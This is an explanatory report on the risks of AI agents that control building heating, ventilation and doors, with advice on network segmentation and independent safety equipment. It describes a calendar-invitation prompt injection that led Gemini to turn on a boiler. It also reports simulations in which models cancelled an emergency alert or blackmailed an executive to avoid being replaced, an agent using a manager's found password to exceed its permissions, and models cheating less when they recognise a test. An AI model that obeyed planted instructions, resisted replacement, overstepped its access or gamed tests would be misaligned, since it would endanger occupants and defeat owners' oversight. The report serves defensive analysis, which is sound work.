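In Gemini, a main model called the orchestrator planned each task and passed parts of it to specialized agents for email, the calendar and the home. As precautions, Google allowed only the orchestrator to start another agent and kept each agent's working material private to that agent. But agents still had to return their results to the orchestrator, and the results of reading a calendar include event titles.

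The researchers put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. Nothing happened when the invitation arrived, but when the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the event titles, including the planted instruction, to the orchestrator. The instruction was to wait for an ordinary reply from the user and then call the home agent, so the boiler came on after the user thanked Gemini.

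The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, as Nassi and colleagues think most people's do. The calendar agent itself could not control the boiler. A company that traced only the links between databases would miss this indirect reach, because the connection ran through text that the model read.

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 attack scenarios, which also include deleting events, stealing emails and starting a video call. For the disinformation scenario, they relied on an earlier demonstration. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, although their own list puts ten of the 14 (71%) in that range. They rated opening the windows as critical and turning on the boiler as high.

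Each rating combines the harm an attack would do with its likelihood. To estimate likelihood, the researchers scored six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and averaged the scores. They then rescored the attacks for an assistant with a full set of defenses.

| What the attacker needs | Without defenses | With defenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialized processors) |
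| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (an email address) | 0 (how the defenses work) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| Action by the user | 2 (a routine question) | 2 (a routine question) |
| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |

The lower likelihood reduces the risk rating from critical to medium for the windows and from high to low for the boiler. The researchers estimated the new scores without attacking the repaired assistant, so the scores are not a test of Google's repairs. "Unlikely" covers averages below 1.2, so just one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and the ratings to high for the windows and medium for the boiler.

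After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google made the assistant ask for the user's confirmation more often, including for device control, and improved its filters for planted instructions. In a reply that Nassi and colleagues include in their paper, Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations internally, and that the defenses worked. This is good evidence that these particular invitations no longer turn on boilers, but weaker evidence that the defenses would stop an attack designed to get around them.

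The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and the equipment was in a home. Gemini's home agent could also control thermostats and locks, but the researchers report no attack on a lock. The method should also work in offices, where an agent may read tenants' complaints, contractors' invoices and visitors' emails all day, and anyone who can send such a message can put text in front of the agent.

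### How often hijacking works now

The developers' latest figures show low success rates for prompt injection attacks. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

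*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model, which scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. Indirect attacks are hidden in material the agent reads, so a building agent that reads email is exposed to them. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, about 29 in every 1,000 indirect attacks still work.

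*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a wider range of results from a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates may be too high for buildings, because contestants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger emailing a building usually can't. They may also be too low, because an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it, and someone who needs a loading door open for one minute might not care about concealment.

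In *LivePI* (2026), a test published in May, email attacks worked between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. In October, *INFUSE* (2026) reported an average attack success rate across 19 models of 19.6% when a language model judged the results, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. The 19 include small or old models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the average overstates the risk from the best current agents. It may be about right for a cheap product whose vendor hasn't updated the model.

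The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. Opus 4.6 is no longer current, but the graphical interface test resembles an agent clicking through a building management workstation more closely than the coding test does.

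Persistence matters because an attacker can easily send another email. At a success rate of 0.5%, the lowest in the competition, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so this estimate is probably too high. In the Opus 4.6 tests, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost always have succeeded, but the actual figure was 78.6%. Attacks evidently fail on some tasks whatever the attacker tries, but an attacker with a list of a thousand buildings can look for ones where they work.

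A perfect score on a security test may mean only that the testers missed an attack that works. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an AI tool that scored a perfect 0.00% in a commissioned test. A researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Security vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to find every model vulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* advertises successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

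These rates come from general office, coding and browsing work, not building controls. An owner can reasonably assume that a current leading model will ignore most planted instructions, but that somebody who keeps trying may eventually get one through. That risk may be acceptable for a meeting-room thermostat, but it is too high for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can unlock the front door.

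### The executive in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which AI models worked as email agents at a fictional company. In the most extreme one, an executive was trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. An automatic alert had gone to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it.

The power to cancel alerts was meant for drills and false alarms. The model was told to cancel an alert only if it was certain the alarm was false, and warned that cancelling could affect people's safety. The simulation also gave the model a motive to misuse this power. Its assigned goal was to promote American interests, and the executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. The executive's death would prevent the replacement.

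Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. It also ran a control version that gave the model no reason to cause the executive's death, and excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of the control runs, because such a model had probably misunderstood the situation. The results cover ten models, all now old.

| Model | Runs in which it cancelled the alert |
| --- | --- |
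| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 0% |

Three successive models from one company, Claude Sonnet 3.6, 3.7 and 4, scored 93%, about zero and 22%, so a building owner can't judge a model by its maker or assume that each new version will be safer than the last. A model with a clean record over 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

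Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely contrived" and doesn't think anyone would, or should, set up a model this way. It also designed its simulations so that the model had to choose between doing harm and failing at its goal. A real agent could write to somebody else, object, or do nothing. The prompts also put the important facts close together, which may have pushed the models to use all of them.

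Anthropic replies that the experiment tested whether models have any limits they won't cross, even under threat. A contrived case can test this, because a model that lets someone die in one artificial story doesn't have an absolute rule against it. But the 94% figure isn't an estimate of how often a building agent would leave a person in danger, because it depends on a chain of events that Anthropic designed to produce the behavior.

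The models' behavior may also depend on whether they treated the scenario as real. In a related scenario, where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. In 21.4% of 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. In 64.8% of runs, it stated that it was in a test, and it blackmailed in only 6.5% of those. More realistic scenarios might therefore produce more misbehavior, but this evidence is suggestive at best, since Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice.

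The control runs are more reassuring for building owners. Without a threat or a conflict of goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential documents, in a single run. An agent that adjusts meeting rooms and has no strong purpose of its own is closer to the control runs than to the server-room scenario. But an owner can create a conflict without meaning to. If an agent is told that cutting the energy bill matters above all else, it has a reason to work against a manager who wants more fresh air during a flu outbreak. Anthropic recommends caution about strongly instructing a model to pursue a particular goal.

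Telling a model not to take a harmful action only partly prevents it. Direct instructions reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its rate of leaking documents to a competitor from 96% to 75%.

The power the model had in the simulation is more realistic than the plot. Honeywell's agents already sort security alarms into real and false ones, although operators can check each decision. If an agent could also cancel the alarms it judged false, it would have much the same power as that model.

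### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the server-room scenario on models from 2026. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports the closest test, a rerun of Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios on newer models from several companies. In the espionage scenario, every model refused to leak the documents, whereas in 2025 all 16 models Anthropic tested leaked documents at least some of the time in one version of that scenario. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were cut off by a length limit partway through what looked like a refusal.

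The researchers who reran the scenarios think a real test needs harder ones that are less widely known. Anthropic had published its code and described the scenarios in detail, so newer models may have learned to recognize them. A refusal in these scenarios therefore doesn't show what a model would do in an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from monitoring the model's use inside the company. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model) involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. Anthropic found no malicious actions and no evasion of oversight.

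This kind of overreach is the most plausible conflict of goals for a building agent. Suppose a tenant complains of the cold, but the agent's account can't change that floor's setpoint. The agent finds the facilities manager's password in a settings file and uses it to raise the setpoint. No attacker was involved and the tenant is warmer, but the agent has broken the one limit that the owner thought was firm.

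At a rate of 0.01%, or one completion in 10,000, an agent that produced 500 completions a day would make such an attempt about once every 20 days. A vendor with one such agent in each of a thousand buildings would see about 50 attempts a day. The true rate may be lower, since Anthropic reported only an upper limit. It may also differ in facilities work, where an agent could meet more or fewer obstacles than at an AI company.

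Anthropic rated Opus 5's overall alignment risk as very low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low for Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger Anthropic model. Both judgments are part of assessments of catastrophic risk, so a model could deserve a low rating and still occasionally use the wrong person's password.

### Models that recognize a test

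Developers rely heavily on tests, and models increasingly notice them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined internal signals during automated safety audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, so readers can't correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the awareness may be more common than the company believes.

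In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the general-access version of the same model, a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a sentence telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

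Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can make it more likely to misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which this happened in some cases after researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to make it less likely to mention being tested. Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't reliably show how often it recognizes one, since it can do so without writing anything down.

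*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini usually acts more safely when it recognizes a test, but sometimes misbehaves because it concludes that it is supposed to demonstrate skill at deception. A building owner therefore can't treat test results as the best case, because in those instances the model behaves worse in the test than it would at work.

An agent can also correctly believe that it is in a test and still cause a real incident. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces one such incident involving OpenAI's agents, notes that those agents recognized that they were in a well-known public test environment. In the reproduction, another model, GLM 5.2, realized that its task was artificial and took it for a test of ability, so it tried methods outside the task's limits.

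An agent in a real building might wrongly decide that it is in a test, though neither of these cases shows that happening. An air-handling unit may keep the name TEST-AHU-2 for years after commissioning, and a broken sensor may report 99°C in an occupied office. An agent that takes these for signs of a simulation might be more willing to experiment with the unit's fan.

An owner can get better evidence from a trial period in which the agent only makes recommendations, because the trial involves the building's actual equipment and tenants and the agent has less reason to suspect it is being tested. The trial still can't show how the agent would behave once it can carry out its own proposals.

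### Misread names and units

An agent can send a harmful command even if it intends no harm and no one is attacking it. Suppose someone asks for a meeting room at 21°C. The agent finds the right setpoint and writes 21, but the controller works in Fahrenheit. Since 21°F is about −6°C, the heating stays off. The agent could have checked the BACnet object's units property, but an installer may have set it wrongly or left it blank.

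These invented examples show how differently such mistakes can turn out.

| What the agent intends | What it writes | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A room at 21°C | 21, to a heating setpoint in Fahrenheit | The heating stays off |
| A room 2°C cooler | A setpoint lower by 2, in Fahrenheit | The room cools by only 1.1°C |
| An outside-air damper 20% open | 0.2, to a control that runs from 0 to 100 | The damper almost closes |
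| No cooling in an empty conference room | "Off", to a unit named CR-4 | The cooling stops in computer room 4 |

The Fahrenheit setpoint of 21 is the easiest error to catch, because a fixed limit could reject it. The damper value of 0.2 is harder to catch because it is within the permitted range and the temperature stays normal, so people may put up with a stuffy room for weeks before anybody checks the ventilation. "Off" is also an ordinary command for a cooling unit, and the only error is that it names the wrong unit. A technician who has worked in the building for a year knows that CR-4 is full of servers, but the agent has to guess from the label.

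An agent should ask when it is unsure, but it may not. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model also invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall. If an agent guesses that the label "CR-4" means conference room 4 and reports "I have switched off the cooling in conference room 4", the facilities manager has no reason to check which room CR-4 is.

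There is little direct evidence about agents making mistakes with equipment. The studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed include a model that could diagnose a fault correctly for the wrong reason, but this is only weak evidence that a model would send a wrong command. The models that Anthropic left out of its server-room results may be more relevant, because they had cancelled a genuine emergency alert when they had no motive to do so. Anthropic's other main experiments covered 16 models and this one covers ten, which suggests that up to six failed this control test. Leaving them out made sense in a study of motives, but a person trapped in a room without oxygen is in the same danger whether the agent misunderstood the alarm or wanted it cancelled.

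None of these experiments documents an agent making a mistake with a commercial building's equipment or harming anyone through such a building's controls. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had turned against its owner as models did in its simulations. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents have not had access to building controls for long and many buildings keep no central log that would show whether an agent contributed to a fault.

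An agent's mistake may also affect more buildings than a person's. A technician who misreads the label CR-4 makes the mistake in one building, where a colleague may know what it means. If a vendor uses one model in a thousand buildings, the model may misread the same abbreviation in all of them and stop cooling rooms it mistakes for empty conference rooms, perhaps on the same hot weekend.

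## Whether network separation stops an agent with permitted access

An agent that misreads a label or obeys a planted instruction can change only the equipment its messages reach. The usual way to limit that reach is network segmentation, dividing a network into parts and restricting the traffic between them. Segmentation works well against unapproved connections but does much less to limit an agent whose connection the owner has approved, because the owner has deliberately opened a path for it.

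The most detailed recent US advice is CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published in April 2026 with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. The agencies wrote it mainly for government organizations and with human intruders in mind, but it also covers building automation and door systems. Zero trust means checking every access request, even from inside the network, and planning as if an intruder had already got in. CISA says network segmentation is often the primary line of defense for operational technology, but warns that on its own it "is not foolproof".

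### Levels, zones and buffer networks

Engineers often sort control equipment into the numbered levels of the Purdue model. The table follows the version in the December 2025 guidance on AI from CISA and ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and adds examples from an office building.

| Level | What belongs there | In an office building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Field devices | Temperature sensors, dampers, door bolts |
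| 1 | Local controllers | Room controllers, door controllers |
| 2 | Local supervision | The operator's panel for one boiler room |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The building management server and its stored readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, calendars, staff records and most AI agents |

The main rule is that messages shouldn't skip levels. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes firewall rules that stop devices at Level 4 from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0. Under these rules, an office laptop can't send a BACnet message directly to a room controller. It has to go through the server at Level 3, where software can check who is making the request. A traditional BACnet controller doesn't check this itself.

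The controllers for a boiler and a front door are both at Level 1, so the Purdue levels don't separate them. ISA/IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, instead groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, which communicate only through controlled links called conduits. An owner might put doors and ventilation in separate zones, joined by one conduit that carries only the number of people on each floor. An agent that got into the ventilation zone would then have no route to the locks. Kroll recommends keeping a building's heating and ventilation, doors, lighting and elevators apart in this way.

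NIST points out that zone boundaries don't stop movement within a zone. An agent that can send messages to one room controller can probably reach every other room controller in the same zone. CISA describes a finer division, down to permission to read or write individual data points, although older controllers may not support it.

Many owners add a buffer network, which engineers call a demilitarized zone, between the office and the building systems. Computers on either side can connect to machines in the buffer, but not directly to each other. Kroll suggests putting remote monitoring portals, analytics tools and integration servers there. An agent's connector would fit there too, and under the December 2025 guidance, new AI connections should use the existing buffer or remote-access route.

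Remote workers log in through a jump host, a locked-down computer in the buffer that is the only way in. This stops a contractor from connecting straight to a controller from home. CISA recommends that the jump host require a second check, such as a code from a phone, and suggests choosing a host that can record sessions and restrict access to certain hours.

A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, is stricter than a firewall. In a common design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so no signal can travel back, whatever the software does. According to NIST, a gateway between Levels 2 and 3 may protect Level 2 and below from an attack on Level 3 or above.

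### What secure BACnet checks

In BACnet Secure Connect, the encrypted variant of the protocol, each device has a certificate, a digital credential issued for that site. Other devices check it before they communicate. Someone with a laptop in the lobby but no certificate can't read, alter or forge messages.

A certificate identifies the device that sent a command, but it can't show whether the command is sensible. Suppose an agent is allowed to adjust the temperature of a nursery in an office building. During a heatwave, the agent reads a planted instruction and sets the nursery's cooling to start at 35°C. The agent's connector has a valid certificate, so the controller, using Secure BACnet, confirms that the command came from an approved device and that nobody altered it on the way. The controller then keeps the cooling off until the room reaches 35°C.

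Encryption can also make such a command harder to notice. NIST warns that monitoring equipment may not be able to detect malicious messages that are encrypted, and suggests collecting traffic before encryption or after decryption. For the nursery, that would mean monitoring the connector or the building server instead of the cable between them.

Many owners lack even the protection that secure BACnet offers. CISA reports that the secure versions of building and industrial protocols are often switched off to simplify integration or keep older equipment working. CISA's second choice is a gateway that wraps the old protocol in an encrypted tunnel, but the controllers behind the gateway still accept commands from one another without checking them.

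CISA also considers authentication more important than secrecy for most control traffic, partly because an expired certificate needn't stop the system if messages are signed but still readable. With full encryption, controllers might stop communicating if the facilities team forgets to renew the certificates.

### One building, three networks

Suppose the building with the nursery has 300 controllers and 12,000 data points, and the owner wants an agent to handle tenants' complaints about the temperature. The owner could build the network in three ways.

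On a flat network, office computers, the agent, the operator's workstation and all the controllers share one network. The agent's connector sends BACnet messages straight to the controllers.

On a segmented network, firewalls separate the office, the buffer and the building systems. The firewall rules for the agent's approved connection might look like this.

| From | To | What may pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
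| Office computers in general | Building network | Nothing |
| The agent's computer | Connector in the buffer | Requests to read points or write setpoints |
| Connector in the buffer | Building server | The same requests, as BACnet messages |
| Jump host in the buffer | Operator's workstation | Screen and keyboard, after a login and a phone code |
| Building server | Database in the buffer | Readings and alarms |

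If only outbound data is allowed, a one-way gateway carries the building server's readings to a database on the office side. The agent only makes recommendations, and a person enters any change at a workstation inside the building.

The results for three kinds of event are quite different.

| Event | Flat network | Segmented, with an approved agent connection | Outbound data only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
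| Unapproved scan from an office computer | All 300 controllers answer | The firewall drops it | It can't get in |
| Facilities manager's password found in a file | Gives the manager's full control | Depends on the checks at the jump host | Works only inside the building |
| Agent sends 35°C to the nursery | Takes effect | Takes effect unless something checks the value | Arrives as a recommendation |

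The scan might start with an innocent request. An employee asks a coding agent why an energy dashboard has stopped updating, and the agent looks for the equipment by sending Who-Is, BACnet's request for devices to identify themselves. On the flat network, the replies give the agent 300 addresses that accept commands. The scan might also cause trouble before the agent sends any command. CISA warns that ordinary active scanning can knock an older device offline.

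If an agent on an employee's computer tries to contact the building systems on a segmented network, the firewall discards the request because no rule allows it. The firewall can also record which computer made the request, which may help the owner find an unregistered agent. But this protection depends on where the computer is connected. If an engineer runs the same agent on a laptop plugged into a socket in the plant room, the laptop is already behind the firewall or one-way gateway. Separate zones would still prevent the agent from finding the door controls, but it could find the ventilation controllers.

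It is harder to predict whether network separation stops an agent with a stolen password. Suppose an agent that maintains scripts finds the facilities manager's password in a settings file. On a flat network, it can log in to the building management system from the computer it is already using, but on the segmented network it has to get through the jump host first. If the manager uses one login for email and building systems, and the jump host doesn't ask for a phone code, the firewall makes almost no difference.

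CISA tells operators to keep separate account directories for the office and the plant, and not to connect their login systems, because an intruder can use stolen credentials for shared accounts to cross the boundary. It cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, which has stolen credentials from office directories. With separate logins and a phone code, the agent gets no further than the jump host's login screen. CISA also recommends keeping the passwords for powerful accounts in a vault that changes them, and granting access only for a limited time, so a password in an old file may no longer work.

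Two weaknesses remain. First, the agent's connector needs its own credential and has no phone to receive a login code. Another agent that copied the credential could do whatever the connector is allowed to do, unless the firewall accepted the credential only from the connector's computer. Second, if the manager logs in through the jump host and then lets a screen-operating agent use the same computer, the agent can use the open session without passing any of the checks itself.

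Remote access is often meant only for viewing readings. CISA notes that owners can't enforce this without software that controls what powerful accounts may do, so a "monitoring" login may also open the form for changing setpoints. If the control network only sends data out, the agent has nothing to log in to from the office network, though the password would still work for a person at the workstation.

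Segmentation is least effective against the command to the nursery. The firewall on the segmented network checks each message's source, destination and type of traffic. The owner wrote a rule that allows the agent's computer to send setpoint changes to the connector, so the firewall lets the command through. The connector passes it to the building server, which passes it to the room's controller.

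Some firewalls can inspect BACnet messages and distinguish read requests from write requests. Blocking all writes would protect the nursery, but it would also stop every useful adjustment the agent makes. A rule that rejected any nursery setpoint above 26°C would be better. But because that rule filters commands by their content, an owner could apply it just as well on a flat network.

The owner can apply least privilege to the approved connection by setting permissions for individual points. If theSconnector may write only to the setpoints of 120 rooms, it can change 1% of the building's 12,000 points, excluding the server room's cooling. But the nursery's setpoint has to be included, because its staff complain about the temperature more than anyone else.

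### Noticing a bad command

A segmented network makes unusual traffic easier to spot. NIST notes that control systems produce more repeatable traffic than offices, so monitoring software can build a baseline of normal activity. An agent probably weakens this advantage. It might correctly change eleven setpoints on Monday and none on Tuesday, which would make the baseline less precise.

Security specialists call it "living off the land" when an intruder does harm with tools that are already on the system. CISA says this works especially well in OT. A hijacked agent does it automatically, since it sends bad commands through the same tool and connection as good ones. CISA suggests alerts for systems that communicate too often, which might expose an agent that acts quickly. Making 120 setpoint changes in two seconds would trigger an alert, but sending a single wrong value for the nursery would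 not.

Kroll adds a check that suits buildings, comparing physical access records with network alerts. If the manager's account changes a setpoint from the basement workstation but her badge shows she left an hour earlier, someone should ask who made the change, since an agent using her open session could have made it.

### Doors managed from the cloud

An agent that opens a door through a supplier's cloud service may never cross the boundary between the office and building networks. Typically, the door controller opens a connection to the supplier's servers and keeps it open. The firewall allows this because the connection starts inside the building. The supplier then sends new permissions and unlock commands back over the same connection.

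An agent with Kisi's "Unlock Lock" tool sends its request over the internet to Kisi, whose servers check the account and pass the command to the door. The door would still open even if the owner had correctly separated every network zone in the building.

The term "outbound-only" can be misleading. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, warns that state-backed and opportunistic attackers target exposed connections. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controls, summarizes one of its eight principles as forcing all traffic to be outbound-only and granting access only when someone needs it. On a firewall, an outbound-only rule usually limits only which side can start a connection, so replies, which can carry commands, still come back. A one-way gateway blocks replies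 too. A buyer told that a door system makes only outbound connections should therefore still assume that it can receive commands.

NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026), the New Zealand announcement, presents the principles as goals, not minimum requirements, so an owner won't fail an inspection for ignoring them. NIST advises making the rules for outgoing connections as strict as those for incoming ones. For cloud-managed doors, the firewall could allow the controllers to contact only the supplier's servers. That would stop a compromised controller from sending data elsewhere, but the agent's unlock command would still arrive because it comes from the supplier. The owner therefore has to limit the agent's account in the supplier's service, for example to the front door during office hours, if the service allows it.

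Network separation also doesn't stop an agent that reaches the controls indirectly. A firewall would treat the onboarding agent's change to Ines's job title like any other update to staff records.

CISA's advice to keep office and building login systems separate is more useful here than any firewall rule. The advice covers the accounts of people who operate the equipment, not badge holders, but a door group that copies its members from the office directory creates a similar dependence on the office system. If the owner cut that link, changing someone's job title in the directory would no longer give them access to the server room. However, a dismissed employee's badge would then keep working until someone removed it from the door system, which is a reason to cut the link only for the most sensitive doors.

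### What a one-way gateway costs

Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* promotes the company's own one-way gateways for protecting even obsolete equipment that nobody can update. The claim is plausible for attacks that would have come through the link where the gateway is installed, because an old BACnet controller can't receive a forged command over a cable that only carries signals away from it.

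The same property stops BACnet from working across the gateway, because BACnet depends on requests and replies. Software on the building side has to read the points and send copies. The receiving side can't report missing messages, so the sender may have to repeat them all. This is a small nuisance for room temperatures collected every few minutes.

Losing remote operation is a much bigger drawback. The facilities manager can't restart a boiler from home on a Sunday, and a hall booking made in the office can't turn on the ventilation. If the gateway also covers the doors, a cloud supplier can't send them new permissions, so a new employee can't get in. Suppose a team looks after 20 buildings, and each needs two small corrections a week that somebody now makes remotely. If each correction instead requires a visit that takes an hour with travel, the team needs another 40 hours a week, which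 is a full-time job.

Building operators with a one-way gateway still need to control what people bring in by hand, because software updates often arrive on USB sticks. CISA treats removable media as a significant route for attacks on isolated systems and recommends checking the digital signatures on files before using them.

Waterfall Security also sells a switch that opens a temporary path around the protection, which suggests that its customers sometimes need a way in. If the owner opened it for two hours a week, the building would be exposed about 1.2% of the time. This limit would stop most random scans, but it would help less against an agent with a queue of changes, because the agent could send all of them, good and bad, as soon as the path opened.

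The gateway makes most sense where a wrong command could hurt somebody and people rarely need to make changes remotely. Ventilation in a laboratory that handles solvents might qualify. Meeting-room controls could stay behind an ordinary firewall, in a separate zone, so that staff can still adjust them from their desks.

CISA recommends designing separated zones that can keep their critical functions running without outside networks. Door controllers with local permissions and heating controllers with local schedules already do this, but a product that calculates its setpoints in the cloud may not. NIST warns that losing network communications can itself trigger a system's fail-safe response, so an owner should find out what the fans do when the network is disconnected before an emergency requires it. CISA also says the plan should name who is authorized to disconnect systems. Otherwise, a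 security team might cut off an agent by shutting down a link that the building's operators need.

### When the boundary fails

A boundary on a network diagram may not exist in the building. CISA lists the usual reasons: someone connects equipment that was supposed to be isolated, misconfigures a virtual network, or writes a firewall rule that allows too much. The KNXlock attacks, which seem to have come through gateways left open to the internet, show how one forgotten connection can defeat the rest of the separation. CISA therefore advises against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone for its security.

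Kroll found that the workstations and servers that control buildings often lack protection against malware. The firewall rules in the example allow these machines through, so the security of a segmented network can depend on an unprotected computer.

Capable AI models can also get past boundaries their developers meant to hold. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, then resumed on October 1 with stricter controls. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented isolated environments as one layer of defense, alongside monitoring and other safeguards. The research model was probably more capable than an agent that adjusts meeting-room settings, but a typical landlord has far fewer security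 engineers than OpenAI.

Official advice is still changing. NIST is revising its OT guide and planned to release a draft for comment later in 2026. CISA recommends treating segmentation as a policy the owner keeps enforcing, rather than a decision the network's designer makes once.

An owner can check the boundary by having someone send a single discovery request from an office computer and confirm that no controller responds. This should be done after each firewall change, with the building engineers' agreement. The approved connection also needs a test. A technician could use the agent's account to try to change the setpoint of an empty storeroom that isn't on the agent's list. If the change goes through, the system isn't enforcing the list.

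## Whether independent safety equipment limits the harm

If an agent's bad command passes every firewall and reaches a boiler, a separate safety device may still stop the boiler from overheating. The device measures the water temperature itself and cuts off the fuel at a fixed limit, whatever the building management system (BMS) has commanded. It works equally well whether the command came from an agent that misread a label, an agent that obeyed a planted instruction or a technician who typed the wrong number.

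Refineries and chemical works have the most developed independent safety equipment, and their engineers can estimate how much protection it gives. Buildings mostly rely on simpler devices, and they usually have no device to limit several of the harms an agent could cause.

### How a safety-instrumented system works

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for these systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industries. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), since revised, describes a safety-instrumented system (SIS) as a combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. On a boiler, the sensor measures the water temperature, the logic solver determines whether it is over the limit, and the final element, an actuator such as a valve, shuts off the fuel. The system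 need not contain software.

The designer must define a safe state for each hazard. This is easy for an overheating boiler, which is safe with the burner off. The system should hold the burner off until somebody resets it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises against trips that reset themselves without good reason. An agent with a "reset fault" tool could defeat this precaution by restarting the boiler after every trip, so resetting is best left to a button on the boiler itself.

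A broken cut-out looks the same as a working one until the boiler overheats, so someone has to proof-test cut-outs periodically and repair any faults they find.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety system fails to act when needed. The IEC uses it to define four safety integrity levels. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists the PFD range for each level and a second measure for systems that must act often.

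| Integrity level | PFD | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Designers may rely much less on ordinary controls than on independent safety equipment. Unless the owner has built the controls to the safety standard, IEC requires a designer to assume that they fail dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years, and that they reduce a risk by less than a factor of ten. By that rule, a temperature limit programmed into a building management system (BMS) is useful but weak protection.

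IEC also restricts what can run a safety function. If a designer wants to use a general-purpose programmable controller at level 2 because of its good record elsewhere, an assessor has to confirm that it "does not use artificial intelligence". The rule dates from 2003, and its drafters presumably wanted safety controllers to behave predictably. They weren't thinking of language models, but an agent that may answer the same request differently tomorrow would be even less suitable.

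### A boiler cut-out in numbers

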